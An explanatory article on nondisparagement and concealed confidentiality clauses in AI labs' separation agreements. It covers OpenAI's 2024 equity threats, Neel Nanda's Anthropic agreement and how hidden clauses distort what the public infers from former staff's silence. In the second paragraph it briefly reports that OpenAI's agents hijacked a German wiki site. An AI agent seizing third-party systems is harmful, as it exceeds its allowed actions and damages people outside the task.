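# Nondisparagement and separation agreements at Anthropic

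## What departing employees sign, and what OpenAI did in 2024

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, used to ask employees who left with severance pay to promise not to criticise it. At least some of them also agreed to keep that promise secret. In July 2024 Anthropic said it was dropping these terms and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. It has since added a narrower commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published document on how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. How freely former staff can speak matters to outsiders, who have few other ways to learn what happens inside the company.

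Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that it is currently up to each lab whether to tell outsiders when something goes wrong with its AI. In one of her examples, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months but disclosed nothing until independent researchers made the matter public. People who have worked inside a lab can sometimes supply this missing information. Lawmakers took notice when a researcher resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with dire warnings about where the technology was heading, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

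### How a separation agreement works

A separation agreement is a contract that an employer and an employee sign when the job ends. If the company pays severance, meaning money beyond the wages and holiday pay it already owes, people usually call the contract a severance agreement. In return for severance, the employee signs a release of claims, giving up the right to sue over anything that happened during the job.

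Each side has to give something for the contract to bind, which lawyers call consideration. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces the laws against discrimination at work, defines it in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* as something of value to which the person is not already entitled. A lump sum equal to a share of the annual salary counts, but pay for unused holiday does not, because the company already owes it.

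The guidance concerns discrimination claims rather than promises of silence, but it gives a fair idea of what American courts look for in agreements of this kind. They ask whether the employee had time to read the papers, whether the employer encouraged or discouraged consulting a lawyer, whether the employee had any say in the terms, and whether the money exceeded what the company already owed. One court upheld a release that a laid-off car-plant worker had signed in exchange for $100,000; she had a lawyer, ample time and some training in contracts. Financial need alone does not invalidate a release. Another employee argued that she had no real choice but to accept ten weeks' pay because she was her grandchildren's guardian and her family's source of income, but the court held that this was not duress. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over who waive age-discrimination claims at least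 21 days to consider the offer and seven days after signing to revoke the agreement.

A release of claims covers past events, but the same document often includes promises about future conduct as well. A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to make negative statements about the other party, and some versions cover even true statements. A confidentiality clause is a promise not to reveal specified information, such as trade secrets or the terms of the agreement itself. If it covers the nondisparagement clause, a departing employee can't criticise the company or explain why they are staying silent. Technology workers also commonly sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it still applies after they leave, whether or not they sign anything else.

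Much of the pay at a start-up is equity, meaning shares or share-like rights, which employees earn gradually. Employees who leave normally keep the equity they have already earned, called vested equity, and lose the unvested rest whether or not they sign anything. In a discussion that simeon_c opened on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter described the usual arrangement as some extra severance pay in exchange for signing, typically worth far less than the unvested equity. The commenter assumed that an OpenAI employee who spoke of giving up equity meant unvested equity, but later added a correction because OpenAI's threat was to vested equity.

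### OpenAI's exit papers

Kelsey Piper made the terms public on 17 May 2024 in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. That week, both leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, at first wrote only "I resigned", and readers wondered why so few former employees would talk. The exit agreement, which Piper had seen, barred signers from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

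*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post written shortly afterwards, quotes excerpts from the contract. The employee agreed to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A disparaging statement, unlike a defamatory one, can be true, so on its face the clause could cover a true remark that made the company look bad. A signer who broke it became liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit in the quoted text.

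Former employees disagreed about how broad these restrictions were. The post also described a separate promise, not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others, as a ban on nearly anything that might lower the company's value. Jacob Hilton, who had signed one of the agreements, thought this was a wild misreading and that the provision was about stealing business relationships. Beth Barnes, another signer and head of research at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, recalled assuming that the nondisparagement clause could not possibly cover reasonable, factual criticism. A court might have agreed with her, but the wording would have deterred a cautious person from testing this.

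Piper's second report for Vox, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and showed how OpenAI got departing employees to sign. Under the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, former employees lost their vested equity if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. The papers also let the company reduce to zero the vested holdings of any employee it had dismissed, at its "sole and absolute discretion". When employees left, OpenAI sent them a letter repeating the 60-day condition, along with the release, which contained the lifelong nondisparagement clause. A general release ordinarily only gives up legal claims, so even an employee who had read the equity terms closely on joining would have had little reason to expect such a clause.

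In practice, people had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. That is a third of the time the law gives older workers to consider waiving age-discrimination claims. One employee asked for another week and was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed under this pressure.

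One departing employee hired a lawyer instead of signing. OpenAI then stopped writing that it could cancel his equity and instead threatened to make him ineligible for future "tender events" unless he signed. OpenAI is a private company, so employees cannot sell their holdings on a stock exchange and have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, known as a tender offer. Someone shut out of every tender offer still owns the equity but may have no way to sell it. Waiting can be stressful even without a threat. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that his vested, locked-up equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressing about what would happen to it.

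The agreement looks legally weak because OpenAI offered equity the employee had already earned in exchange for the promise of silence, and that is not consideration under the EEOC's definition. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called the threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Barnes later understood from legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Still, a former employee with most of their savings tied up in OpenAI would have had to risk those savings on a lawsuit to prove this, against a company that also controlled whether and when they could sell their equity.

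The best-known employee to refuse to sign was Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left two years later, after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human level. In the thread that simeon_c started, he estimated that the equity he was giving up would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth had he kept it. TIME put the sum at about $2 million. He refused because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he added that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

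In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked every advanced AI company to commit not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to retaliate against such criticism by hindering "any vested economic benefit". That phrase covers blocking the sale of shares as well as cancelling them. The letter also made the terms at other companies, including Anthropic, a matter of public interest.

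### The apology and the release

After Piper's report appeared, OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources told her this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked OpenAI's spokesperson whether it was a change, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded in a post that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He said the company had never used it and apologised, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

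The documents that Vox published four days later made this harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated April 2023, that gave OpenAI its powers over vested equity, and Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Altman may have signed without taking in every clause, and the signatures do not prove that he knew what his staff were telling people who left. They do show that the company's most senior people had signed documents containing the terms. Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never clawed back equity could also be true even if the company had kept people from selling it. Asked about that tactic, OpenAI said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

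On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo obtained by CNBC (2024) that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. The company said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the people released as a majority of past employees. OpenAI later adopted a whistleblowing policy.

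A release of this sort, in which the company frees a former employee from a promise, ends the duty altogether. A non-enforcement promise is weaker because the duty stays in the contract and the company states only that it will not act on a breach. OpenAI told some former employees that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" and told others that it was releasing them from any nondisparagement provision. It emailed Barnes to release her from the clause in her exit agreement and to promise not to enforce similar terms elsewhere, although the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both parties. She was unsure what legal force the email had.

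OpenAI released one person who had worked there in 2017 from the nondisparagement clause but not from the duty to keep the clause secret. Announcing the release would have revealed the clause, so the former employee wrote back to ask for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed.

### How many people signed

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* is the only public attempt to count the people affected. It listed former OpenAI staff, using some data from a database called AI Watch, and concluded that over 500 people may have signed such agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released. The title refers to warrant canaries, which are statements on company websites that no government has secretly demanded customer data. If the statement disappears, readers can guess why. The paper invited former employees who were free of the agreement to say so in the comments, which would make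 the silence of the others more informative.

Both numbers need careful interpretation. The 500 comes from an admittedly incomplete list of people who had left and an assumption that most people leaving would have signed under such pressure; nobody had seen 500 signed agreements. Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot, who held posts in AI policy or safety evaluation, were initially named among the people who might be bound. Their names were removed after all three reported that they had never signed.

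The five were people who chose to speak publicly, so their number is probably a poor guide to how many were still bound by the promise. Piper said in the discussion that she was quite confident OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely. Around half a dozen former employees she had known before the release had since told her they were free, and many others had confirmed the same. Leaving aside mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, and people who had signed earlier could get released by writing to the company. Hilton suggested more ordinary reasons for the silence, including that most people do not want to be associated with a controversy and were not planning to disparage a former employer anyway. Another participant still found it strange that people in policy and evaluation jobs, whose work depends on outsiders trusting their independence,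 had not clarified their position. That complaint seems reasonable, but Piper was in touch with the people concerned, and her evidence about who had been freed is better than an inference from silence.

She could not rule out an exception for the mutual agreements. She counted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, among the people still under one, and thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had left OpenAI to found the company, probably were too. If she was right, Anthropic's leaders in May 2024 were bound by a promise not to disparage OpenAI while Anthropic was asking departing staff for a similar promise about itself.

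## The promise not to criticise, and the promise to hide it

The public learned of Anthropic's terms about six weeks after OpenAI's came out in May 2024, from a short LessWrong comment by Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. He wrote that he was confident Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign nondisparagement agreements like OpenAI's, with nondisclosure agreements covering them. In plainer terms, he said Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company, or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about the promise. *AI #72*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter on AI, placed the comment in the previous week. Zvi's *AI #71* (2024) had appeared on 5 July, so Habryka must have written the comment around the start of that month.

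He offered no documents. His confidence rested on private information he could not share, and he declined to answer questions that might have exposed a source, including how many times he thought Anthropic had done this. For the same reason, he used "employee" for both current and former staff. He said he was not aware of Anthropic withholding vested equity, as OpenAI had threatened to do, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

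Outsiders had little to check this against. A full-time Anthropic employee replied that they had reread their contract a few days earlier and found no such promise. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI's current staff would have found nothing either, because the promise was in the papers people received when they left. When someone asked whether anyone from Anthropic would deny being under such an agreement, a person who had left in June 2023 said that they were not under one and that nobody had offered them one, so the practice cannot have applied to everyone.

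Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies what goes on inside neural networks, confirmed this. He had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and signed what he called a concealed non-disparagement. He could now discuss it because Anthropic had just released him from it. He did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind. If he was right, Anthropic had made such an offer to at least two people, and the other contract may have differed from his.

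### The text of one agreement

When a reader asked for the terms, Nanda posted the two clauses that mattered. No other wording from an Anthropic separation agreement is public.

In the first clause, each side promised not to make or publish "any disparaging or untrue remark about the other party", or about its directors, officers or employees. Because the two adjectives are joined by "or", a false remark breaks the promise, and so does a true remark that disparages. Drafters who wanted to stop only damaging falsehoods could have written "and". Read literally, the clause also forbids false compliments, though a lawsuit over one seems unlikely.

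The rest of the wording is broad too. "Make" covers a remark to one friend as well as a published one. The signer also promised not to "cause" such a remark, so passing a criticism to a journalist or asking a former colleague to post it would count. The clause has no end date, and it applies even if the remark does no harm and wasn't meant to. On this one point Anthropic's wording was wider than OpenAI's, which was limited to remarks reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Someone who had signed OpenAI's agreement could argue that a complaint over dinner didn't qualify, an argument that wasn't available to Nanda.

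Nanda's clause was also broader than the one in at least one ordinary start-up contract, because it wasn't limited to particular audiences. A participant in the LessWrong discussion posted the nondisparagement clause from a severance letter that a law firm had supplied for their own company. That clause also covered true statements, but only those made to certain audiences, such as media outlets, industry groups, financial institutions, customers, and current or former employees, so an employee could still have complained to a spouse.

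The clause begins by setting aside term 6.3, which dealt with Nanda's farewell letter to Anthropic's staff. Nanda did not think the letter was disparaging or untrue, and explained the reference as a precaution. It was probably sensible, because the clause does not define "disparaging" and even a friendly goodbye might say what the company could do better.

Anthropic made the same promise to Nanda, which had some value to him because AI research is a small field and a former employer's criticism could keep someone from getting a job. But the exchange was less equal than the wording suggests. In return for Anthropic's silence about one researcher, Nanda gave up criticising a company whose decisions affect a great many people. His promise also protected every Anthropic employee individually, while it is doubtful that the company's promise would stop an engineer from disparaging him on their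 own account. A mutual agreement can even work against the person leaving, as it did for the people OpenAI left out of its release.

Both sides could still make a protected disclosure, the UK employment law term for legally protected whistleblowing. They could also report a crime to the police or a regulatory breach to a regulator, and take part in any resulting investigation or proceedings. These exceptions apply to the whole agreement, including the duty of secrecy, so Nanda could have shown the police the contract itself.

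The exceptions are more useful to someone who has seen a crime than to someone with the worries that people at AI companies tend to have. In mid-2022 it was legal to train a very powerful model, and neither Britain nor the United States had a regulator for such models. An employee who thought the company was moving too fast or testing too little would have had no offence to report and no obvious office to report it to. The exception for police and regulators does not cover journalists, legislators, researchers at other labs or people considering a job at Anthropic. A signer could speak to them only as far as British whistleblowing law allowed, and few people would want to work out those limits for themselves.

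In the second clause, both parties agreed to keep confidential "the terms and existence of this agreement", the circumstances leading to the end of Nanda's engagement, and the completion of the agreement. The clause exempted the farewell letter and the references that Anthropic could give him. It also included some legal boilerplate and two limited exceptions that Nanda had asked for. He preferred not to publish the exceptions and did not think they changed anything.

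Confidentiality about an agreement's terms hides the sum of money and the promise not to criticise, and confidentiality about the circumstances hides why the person left. Confidentiality about the agreement's existence hides the fact that there is a contract at all. Nanda could not have told a friend even that there was an agreement. The start-up letter's confidentiality clause covered its terms, its contents and the negotiations behind it, but did not mention its existence. Someone who signed it could arguably tell a friend, "I signed a severance agreement and I can't discuss what's in it", and the friend would guess the rest.

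Nanda's agreement may not be typical. It refers to "the Consultant's engagement", so on paper he was a consultant rather than an employee, and it relies on UK law. The agreements Anthropic gave staff in San Francisco may have been worded differently. Habryka's description also included a promise not to say anything that might hurt Anthropic's business, which appears in neither of Nanda's clauses. Without a second text, it is unclear whether Habryka was paraphrasing loosely or describing a broader American version.

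### Four things a signer might want to say

In a hypothetical case, someone who has signed these two clauses truthfully tells an interviewer, "They cut the safety testing short to meet a launch date." The remark lowers the listener's opinion of the company, so on an ordinary reading it breaks the promise not to criticise. The speaker could argue that factual criticism doesn't count, as Beth Barnes had assumed of OpenAI's clause, but only a court could settle the point.

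Even a neutral account of events can break the confidentiality clause. "I was there for six months, we disagreed about what I should work on, and we agreed to part" makes nobody look bad, but it describes the circumstances leading up to the end of the engagement. The signer could say "I was there for six months and then I left", which leaves out the reason, although the interviewer wants to know it. Other neutral facts, such as how many people worked on a team, fall outside both clauses, though the confidentiality duties that technology workers accept on joining may still cover them.

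The agreement explicitly allows the signer to report a "regulatory breach" by the company to a regulator, and the signer can enclose a copy of the contract. A warning to the same regulator about something dangerous but lawful is less clearly protected, because it doesn't report a breach. The signer would have to rely on the whistleblowing exception instead.

The last statement, "I can't comment because I signed something," contains no criticism and reveals no trade secret. An honest person in this position would probably want to say it more than anything else, because it at least warns the listener not to read too much into their silence. It is still a breach, because it reveals that the agreement exists. Nanda confirmed that his contract was very explicit about this.

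A direct question is harder still, because a signer who is asked "Are you free to criticise Anthropic?" lies by answering yes and breaches the agreement by answering no. Declining to answer reveals the agreement, unless the signer always declines such questions, even when there is nothing to hide. Intelligence agencies neither confirm nor deny things for this reason.

### What the concealment adds

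A concealed nondisparagement clause is one whose existence the signer may not reveal. The abbreviation "NDA" makes such clauses harder to discuss because people use it for both nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements. Most readers would think an ordinary nondisclosure agreement about trade secrets is reasonable, and "she signed an NDA" gives them no reason to suspect anything more.

The promise not to criticise reduces the number of warnings the public hears, and the promise of secrecy keeps the public from knowing that any are missing, so people take silence for reassurance.

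A small calculation separates the two. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious safety problem. Then someone leaves the company. If the problem exists, a leaver who is free to speak does so with probability 60%. If it doesn't, there is still a 5% chance that the leaver complains in public about something. The reader hears nothing. Silence had a probability of 40% if there was a problem and 95% if there wasn't, so the reader should now put the chance of a problem at

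0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. Silence from a free person is fairly good news.

Now suppose that 80% of leavers have signed a nondisparagement clause and never speak. The probability of silence is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.88 if there is a problem and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99 if there isn't. After hearing nothing, the reader should lower their estimate of the chance of a problem only from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.99), or about 47%.

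The nondisparagement clause alone does damage, because it lowers the chance that a leaver warns the public of a real problem from 60% to 12%. A reader who knows about the clause can allow for the missing warnings. Hearing none, that reader still puts the chance of a problem near 47% and may look for evidence elsewhere. A reader who has never heard of the clause puts it at 30% and feels reassured. Concealing the clause causes this 17-point difference.

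The mistake grows as more people leave. The table extends the example to five people who leave silently, assuming each decides independently whether to speak. It also adds a case in which only 20% have signed.

| Share of leavers who signed and never speak | Chance of a problem after one silent leaver | Chance of a problem after five silent leavers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 35% | 4% |
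| 80% | 47% | 36% |

After five people leave without criticising the company, a reader who wrongly assumes that all leavers are free to criticise it will be almost certain that it has no problem. If 80% of leavers have signed a promise not to criticise it, the reader should put the chance of a problem above one in three.

Both main inputs probably overstate the effect in Anthropic's case. Nobody has published the share of its leavers who signed. The person who left in June 2023 received no offer, and companies usually pay severance to people they dismiss or lay off rather than to people who resign, so the true share could be closer to 20% than to 80%. The 60% is probably too high as well, because most people who leave a company never discuss it in public, as Jacob Hilton observed about OpenAI. Concealment misleads the public less when few people would have talked anyway. If a free leaver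 speaks with a probability of only 10% when there is a problem and 1% when there isn't, one silence lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a problem to 48% without any clause and to just under 50% when 80% have signed.

Secret nondisparagement clauses can also harm companies that don't use them. Suppose a reader has learned that such clauses exist and thinks there is an even chance that another lab uses them on 80% of its leavers. With the original numbers, one silent departure from that lab should move the reader's estimate to about 40%. If the lab has never used such a clause, the estimate should have been 30%, but the lab has no easy way to prove that it hasn't used one.

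Letting people disclose the clause would fix much of this, even if the promise not to criticise stayed in place. If every signer admitted to having signed, a signer's silence would leave the estimate at 50%, where it began, while silence from someone who left without signing would lower it to 30%. Readers still wouldn't get the signers' warnings, but they would know whose silence to treat as evidence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* addressed the same problem by asking people who were free to criticise the company to say so publicly.

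This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that who signs is unrelated to whether there is a problem. A company might press hardest for a signature from someone who leaves after a quarrel about safety, and then "I signed something" would itself suggest a problem. Or the people with the most to say might refuse to sign despite the money, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, and then the signers would mostly have little to report.

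Permission to disclose also helps only if people use it. A former employee of Wave, a mobile-money company, recalled negotiating for the right to mention such an agreement and being ready to walk away without it. They then hardly used that right, because Wave came up in their writing only as a passing example and adding a legal notice to each mention seemed like too much trouble. They later wondered whether they should have added one whenever they wrote something positive about the company.

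That worry is fair, because a concealed clause makes both praise and silence less reliable as evidence about a company. By July 2024 Nanda had recommended safety jobs at Anthropic to several friends, and he stood by the advice once he was free to say otherwise. But a friend who asked him about the company's faults before his release would have had no way of knowing that he had promised not to criticise it. Job applicants who question former staff face the same problem. One participant in the LessWrong discussion resolved to ask every future employer about its termination contracts before joining, when an applicant has the most bargaining power. This is a good idea, but few people would think to ask while the contracts are secret.

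A clause that covers its own existence is also hard to expose. Signers cannot reveal it without breaking their word, so the news has to come from the company, from somebody who saw the papers without signing them, or from a signer who breaks the agreement. One reader opposed Anthropic's work but was uneasy about this last possibility. The reader asked Habryka whether his source had been under a contract not to tell him, and argued that people need to be able to trust each other with secrets. Habryka declined to answer. Another participant thought the breach, if there had been one, mattered less because Anthropic had lifted the agreement soon after it became an issue. A source deciding whether to speak, however, would have had to guess how the company would react.

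Companies have ordinary business reasons for confidentiality in severance contracts. The participant who posted the start-up letter said that companies don't want other employees to learn what a colleague received and demand the same, perhaps in quite different circumstances. The person leaving may also want privacy, particularly after a dismissal, and a mutual clause requires the company to keep quiet about what happened. These are good reasons to hide the sum and the circumstances, but they don't justify hiding the promise not to criticise, which a company could exempt from confidentiality in one sentence while keeping everything else private. The same participant thought that a departing employee could probably have won this exemption just by asking. That may be right, but the employee would first have to notice, while losing a job, that the word "existence" made the promise itself secret.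 Nanda negotiated changes to other parts of his agreement but did not push back on this one.

Zvi thought it reasonably normal for a company to ask people it dismisses for a nondisparagement promise in return for severance, provided they can disclose the agreement and it has an exception for safety. Nanda's agreement could not be disclosed, and it exempted safety concerns only if they qualified as a protected disclosure, a crime or a regulatory breach.

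## Severance pay offered for silence, compared with equity taken away

Anthropic paid Nanda cash to make these promises. He had no equity in the company, and Anthropic did not threaten to take back anything he had already earned, so he would have lost only the payment by refusing. A departing OpenAI employee who refused could lose shares earned over several years.

Suppose two people each leave a job with vested shares worth $500,000. The first is offered $50,000 in severance for signing a nondisparagement agreement, so she has $550,000 if she signs and $500,000 if she refuses. The second learns that the company will cancel $50,000 of his shares unless he signs, so he has $500,000 if he signs and $450,000 if he refuses. Signing is worth $50,000 to each of them, so in purely financial terms the offers are equally hard to turn down. But the first employee is paid for her promise, while the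 second only keeps shares he already owned.

The real sums were probably much further apart. Lee Hecht Harrison, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, surveyed 685 senior human-resources staff in the United States for its *Severance & Separation Benefits Benchmark Study* (2020). Among employers that pay a flat number of weeks by rank, severance averaged about 12 to 22 weeks' pay. An engineer earning $300,000 a year would get about $92,000 for 16 weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo's equity in OpenAI was worth about $2 million, more than twenty times as much.

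The distinction also affects whether a promise of silence is binding, because severance counts as consideration and vested equity does not. This makes the severance agreement harder to escape, even though it is the fairer of the two.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to Habryka on LessWrong that the company had never tied nondisparagement agreements to vested equity, and that nobody had ever risked losing vested equity by criticising the company. This is the company's own account, but Habryka had already said he knew of no such threat, and he did not dispute this part of the reply, though he disputed others. Unvested equity is different: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety, left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

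McCandlish added that tying the clauses to vested equity would be "highly unusual". That is probably right, although companies do take money back from former employees who break their promises. In Lee Hecht Harrison's survey, 39% of employers said they enforced covenants by clawing back long-term incentives, which often include shares. But those covenants included promises not to join a competitor or poach staff, and the figure does not separate vested from unvested awards, so it is not evidence that many employers threaten vested shares over criticism.

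### Who was asked to sign

According to McCandlish, Anthropic had included nondisparagement terms "by default in severance agreements, and in some non-US employment contracts". He described these as narrow cases. Habryka objected that a default sounded like the opposite of narrow, but accepted the correction when another reader pointed out that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off. Ivan Vendrov, who left in June 2023, was not offered severance.

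This account is also consistent with the full-time employee finding no such term in their contract. A second current employee said they were under no such agreement and would refuse to sign one that required them to keep its existence secret.

The non-US employment contracts are harder to classify. People who sign a nondisparagement clause when they are hired get a job in return and lose nothing they already own. But the clause then binds everyone on that contract, including people who later resign without severance. Habryka thought asking for the promise at the start of a job would have been very weird, and noted that not even OpenAI had done it. McCandlish did not name the countries or give the wording, and it is unclear whether these clauses continued after the job ended.

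Anthropic has not published how many people signed or how much it paid them. Habryka asked what fraction of former staff had received an offer, and whether any of them had resigned voluntarily, but McCandlish's published replies do not settle either question. In one reply, collected on LessWrong under *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, he conceded the practice by writing that Anthropic was "not claiming" never to have offered a confidential agreement, but he did not say how common such offers were.

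In Lee Hecht Harrison's survey, 73% of employers paid severance in layoffs or restructurings, and about 26% paid it when someone left voluntarily. If Anthropic behaved like most of them, the clause mainly applied to people it had asked to leave. Those people may be bitter, but they may also have lost their jobs after a disagreement that the public would want to hear about.

### Nanda's bargain

Nanda is the only signer to have described the deal in any detail. He did not publish the payment amount, but he said there was "nothing shady going on" like what OpenAI had attempted.

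Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement to Nanda and negotiate changes on his behalf. The company recommended the lawyer he used, but was willing to pay for one he chose himself. Nanda thought this was good and ethical, and as far as he knew, few companies would have done it. OpenAI, by contrast, responded to one employee's lawyer with a new threat. Nanda's agreement looks fair by the tests that American courts apply to releases.

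Even so, Nanda came to think that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely. He had not seriously considered declining to sign, and he wasn't sure what he would do if he had the choice again. The lawyer's job was to protect Nanda's interests, and on an ordinary view of those interests, cash in return for not criticising a company he mostly liked was a good deal. Once he was free to criticise Anthropic, his main criticism was that it might be too willing to push AI capabilities forward and worsen the race between labs. A lawyer would have had little reason to consider how valuable that criticism might be to other people.

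### Is the clause standard?

The start-up founder who posted a severance letter in the LessWrong discussion gave the fullest defence of Anthropic. The founder argued that such clauses are standard, that they protect companies against one-sided accounts, and that anyone who dislikes them may decline to sign.

The founder had received two severance templates, one from a leading Silicon Valley investor's human-resources team and the other from a leading law firm. Both included nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses, as did the top three Google results for "severance agreement template". The founder also cited figures from Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, which estimated that 70–80% of start-ups would have a similar nondisparagement clause and 80–90% a similar confidentiality clause. One of the founders of Wave, the mobile-money company, had separately guessed about 75% for the larger companies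 backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

Employment writers mostly agree that nondisparagement clauses are ordinary. Fortune (2023) called confidentiality and nondisparagement the "two standard provisions" of severance agreements, in an article about a US labor board ruling against a hospital that had drafted both too broadly. WorldatWork's *Provide a Smooth Transition with Better Severance Packages in 2023* also described some form of nondisparagement agreement as standard. Neither gives a figure for how many employers use them.

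Few surveys count how often employers use nondisparagement terms, and the best count is lower than the guesses. When Lee Hecht Harrison asked employers which covenants they used, 82% named confidentiality and only 31% named nondisparagement. The question was not limited to severance agreements, and only 57 of the 685 respondents worked in technology, so the rate among Silicon Valley start-ups could be much higher. HR Dive reported that in a Pennsylvania State University survey of nearly 2,000 people, including job seekers and employment lawyers, about 45% of workers said they were subject to nondisclosure agreements. The article gives figures for noncompete, arbitration and several other terms, but not for nondisparagement.

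So the first premise is probably true of start-ups that use the big law firms' paperwork, but unproven for employers in general. It also matters which clause is standard, because the founder's template was milder than Nanda's agreement on audiences and secrecy, but harsher in that only the employee promised anything. Spurling, a human-resources specialist quoted in Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren't gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023), advised people to ask for mutual terms and called this "a very reasonable ask".

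The defense that nondisparagement clauses are standard practice does not cover Anthropic's non-US employment contracts. Wave's founder quoted someone on Y Combinator's internal forum who said that the major Silicon Valley law firms usually put nondisparagement in the severance template and leave it out of the employment agreement. That person would have seen it as a red flag in an employment agreement. Practice in other countries may differ, but nobody defending Anthropic showed that it does.

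### Protection against one-sided accounts

Critics of the clauses sometimes underrate the second premise. Wave's founder argued that dismissals are messy and that the person leaving often has a distorted or incomplete understanding of why it happened. The company may be unable to correct that understanding, because the real reasons can involve confidential facts about other employees and because anything it says could end up in a lawsuit. If the former employee goes public, the company can't easily respond. The founder believed that Wave's clauses had prevented unfair criticism in a few cases, although a company is not the best judge of whether criticism of it is unfair.

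This justifies a much smaller promise than the one Nanda made. Another participant in the discussion accepted that a company might reasonably pay someone not to complain about being fired, and proposed a contract that did only that. The signer could tell people about the deal, and could still criticize the company years later if public information convinced them it was doing the wrong thing. The founder's argument gives no reason to reject this version. A former employee who says Anthropic is releasing models too quickly isn't giving a one-sided account of a dismissal, and Anthropic can answer that criticism without revealing anything about its staff.

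A company would also keep most of its legal protection without the nondisparagement clause, because the most valuable part of a severance agreement for an employer is generally the release of legal claims, as Fortune explained. Three-quarters of the employers in Lee Hecht Harrison's survey required a release in exchange for severance. An employer could keep paying the same amount for that release without restricting what the signer says.

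### Freedom to decline

Refusing to sign costs a departing employee only a few weeks' or months' salary, which is why the founder wrote, "Hey, you're free to just not sign it." Someone with savings can turn down three months' pay. This is the main difference from OpenAI, where refusing could cost people equity that made up most of their family's wealth, which few could give up.

Three months' pay still matters to a person who has just lost a job, as the experiences of two former Wave employees show. The one who won the right to mention the agreement had savings and had grown up watching their mother, a lawyer, read documents before signing them. This employee thought that some colleagues could not have afforded even a few days' delay, and that short deadlines were perhaps the most antisocial part of the practice. The other employee noticed the clause and objected, and the company referred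 them to somebody else. Judging by old emails, they seem to have then run out of time and signed. Their family could have managed without the severance, but it was enough money that they did not want to risk losing it.

Few people will refuse in these conditions, even if they understand the clause and dislike it. This isn't coercion, since the employer owes them nothing more. Nearly everyone signs, but that is poor evidence that they thought the promise harmless.

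### People outside the bargain

Habryka thought Anthropic's agreements did similar harm to public discussion even without threatening equity. The public learns equally little from a researcher who accepts $50,000 to keep quiet and one who keeps quiet to save $2 million in shares.

He had made the same complaint about Wave, a company unrelated to AI. He had recommended it for years, and felt betrayed when he learned that it had paid former staff not to criticise it or disclose the agreement. A participant in that discussion pointed out that the company and the employee both gain from such a deal, but it harms outsiders such as future job applicants, who have no say in it. The employee's freedom to decline does not help these outsiders, even if the deal is fair to the two parties who sign it.

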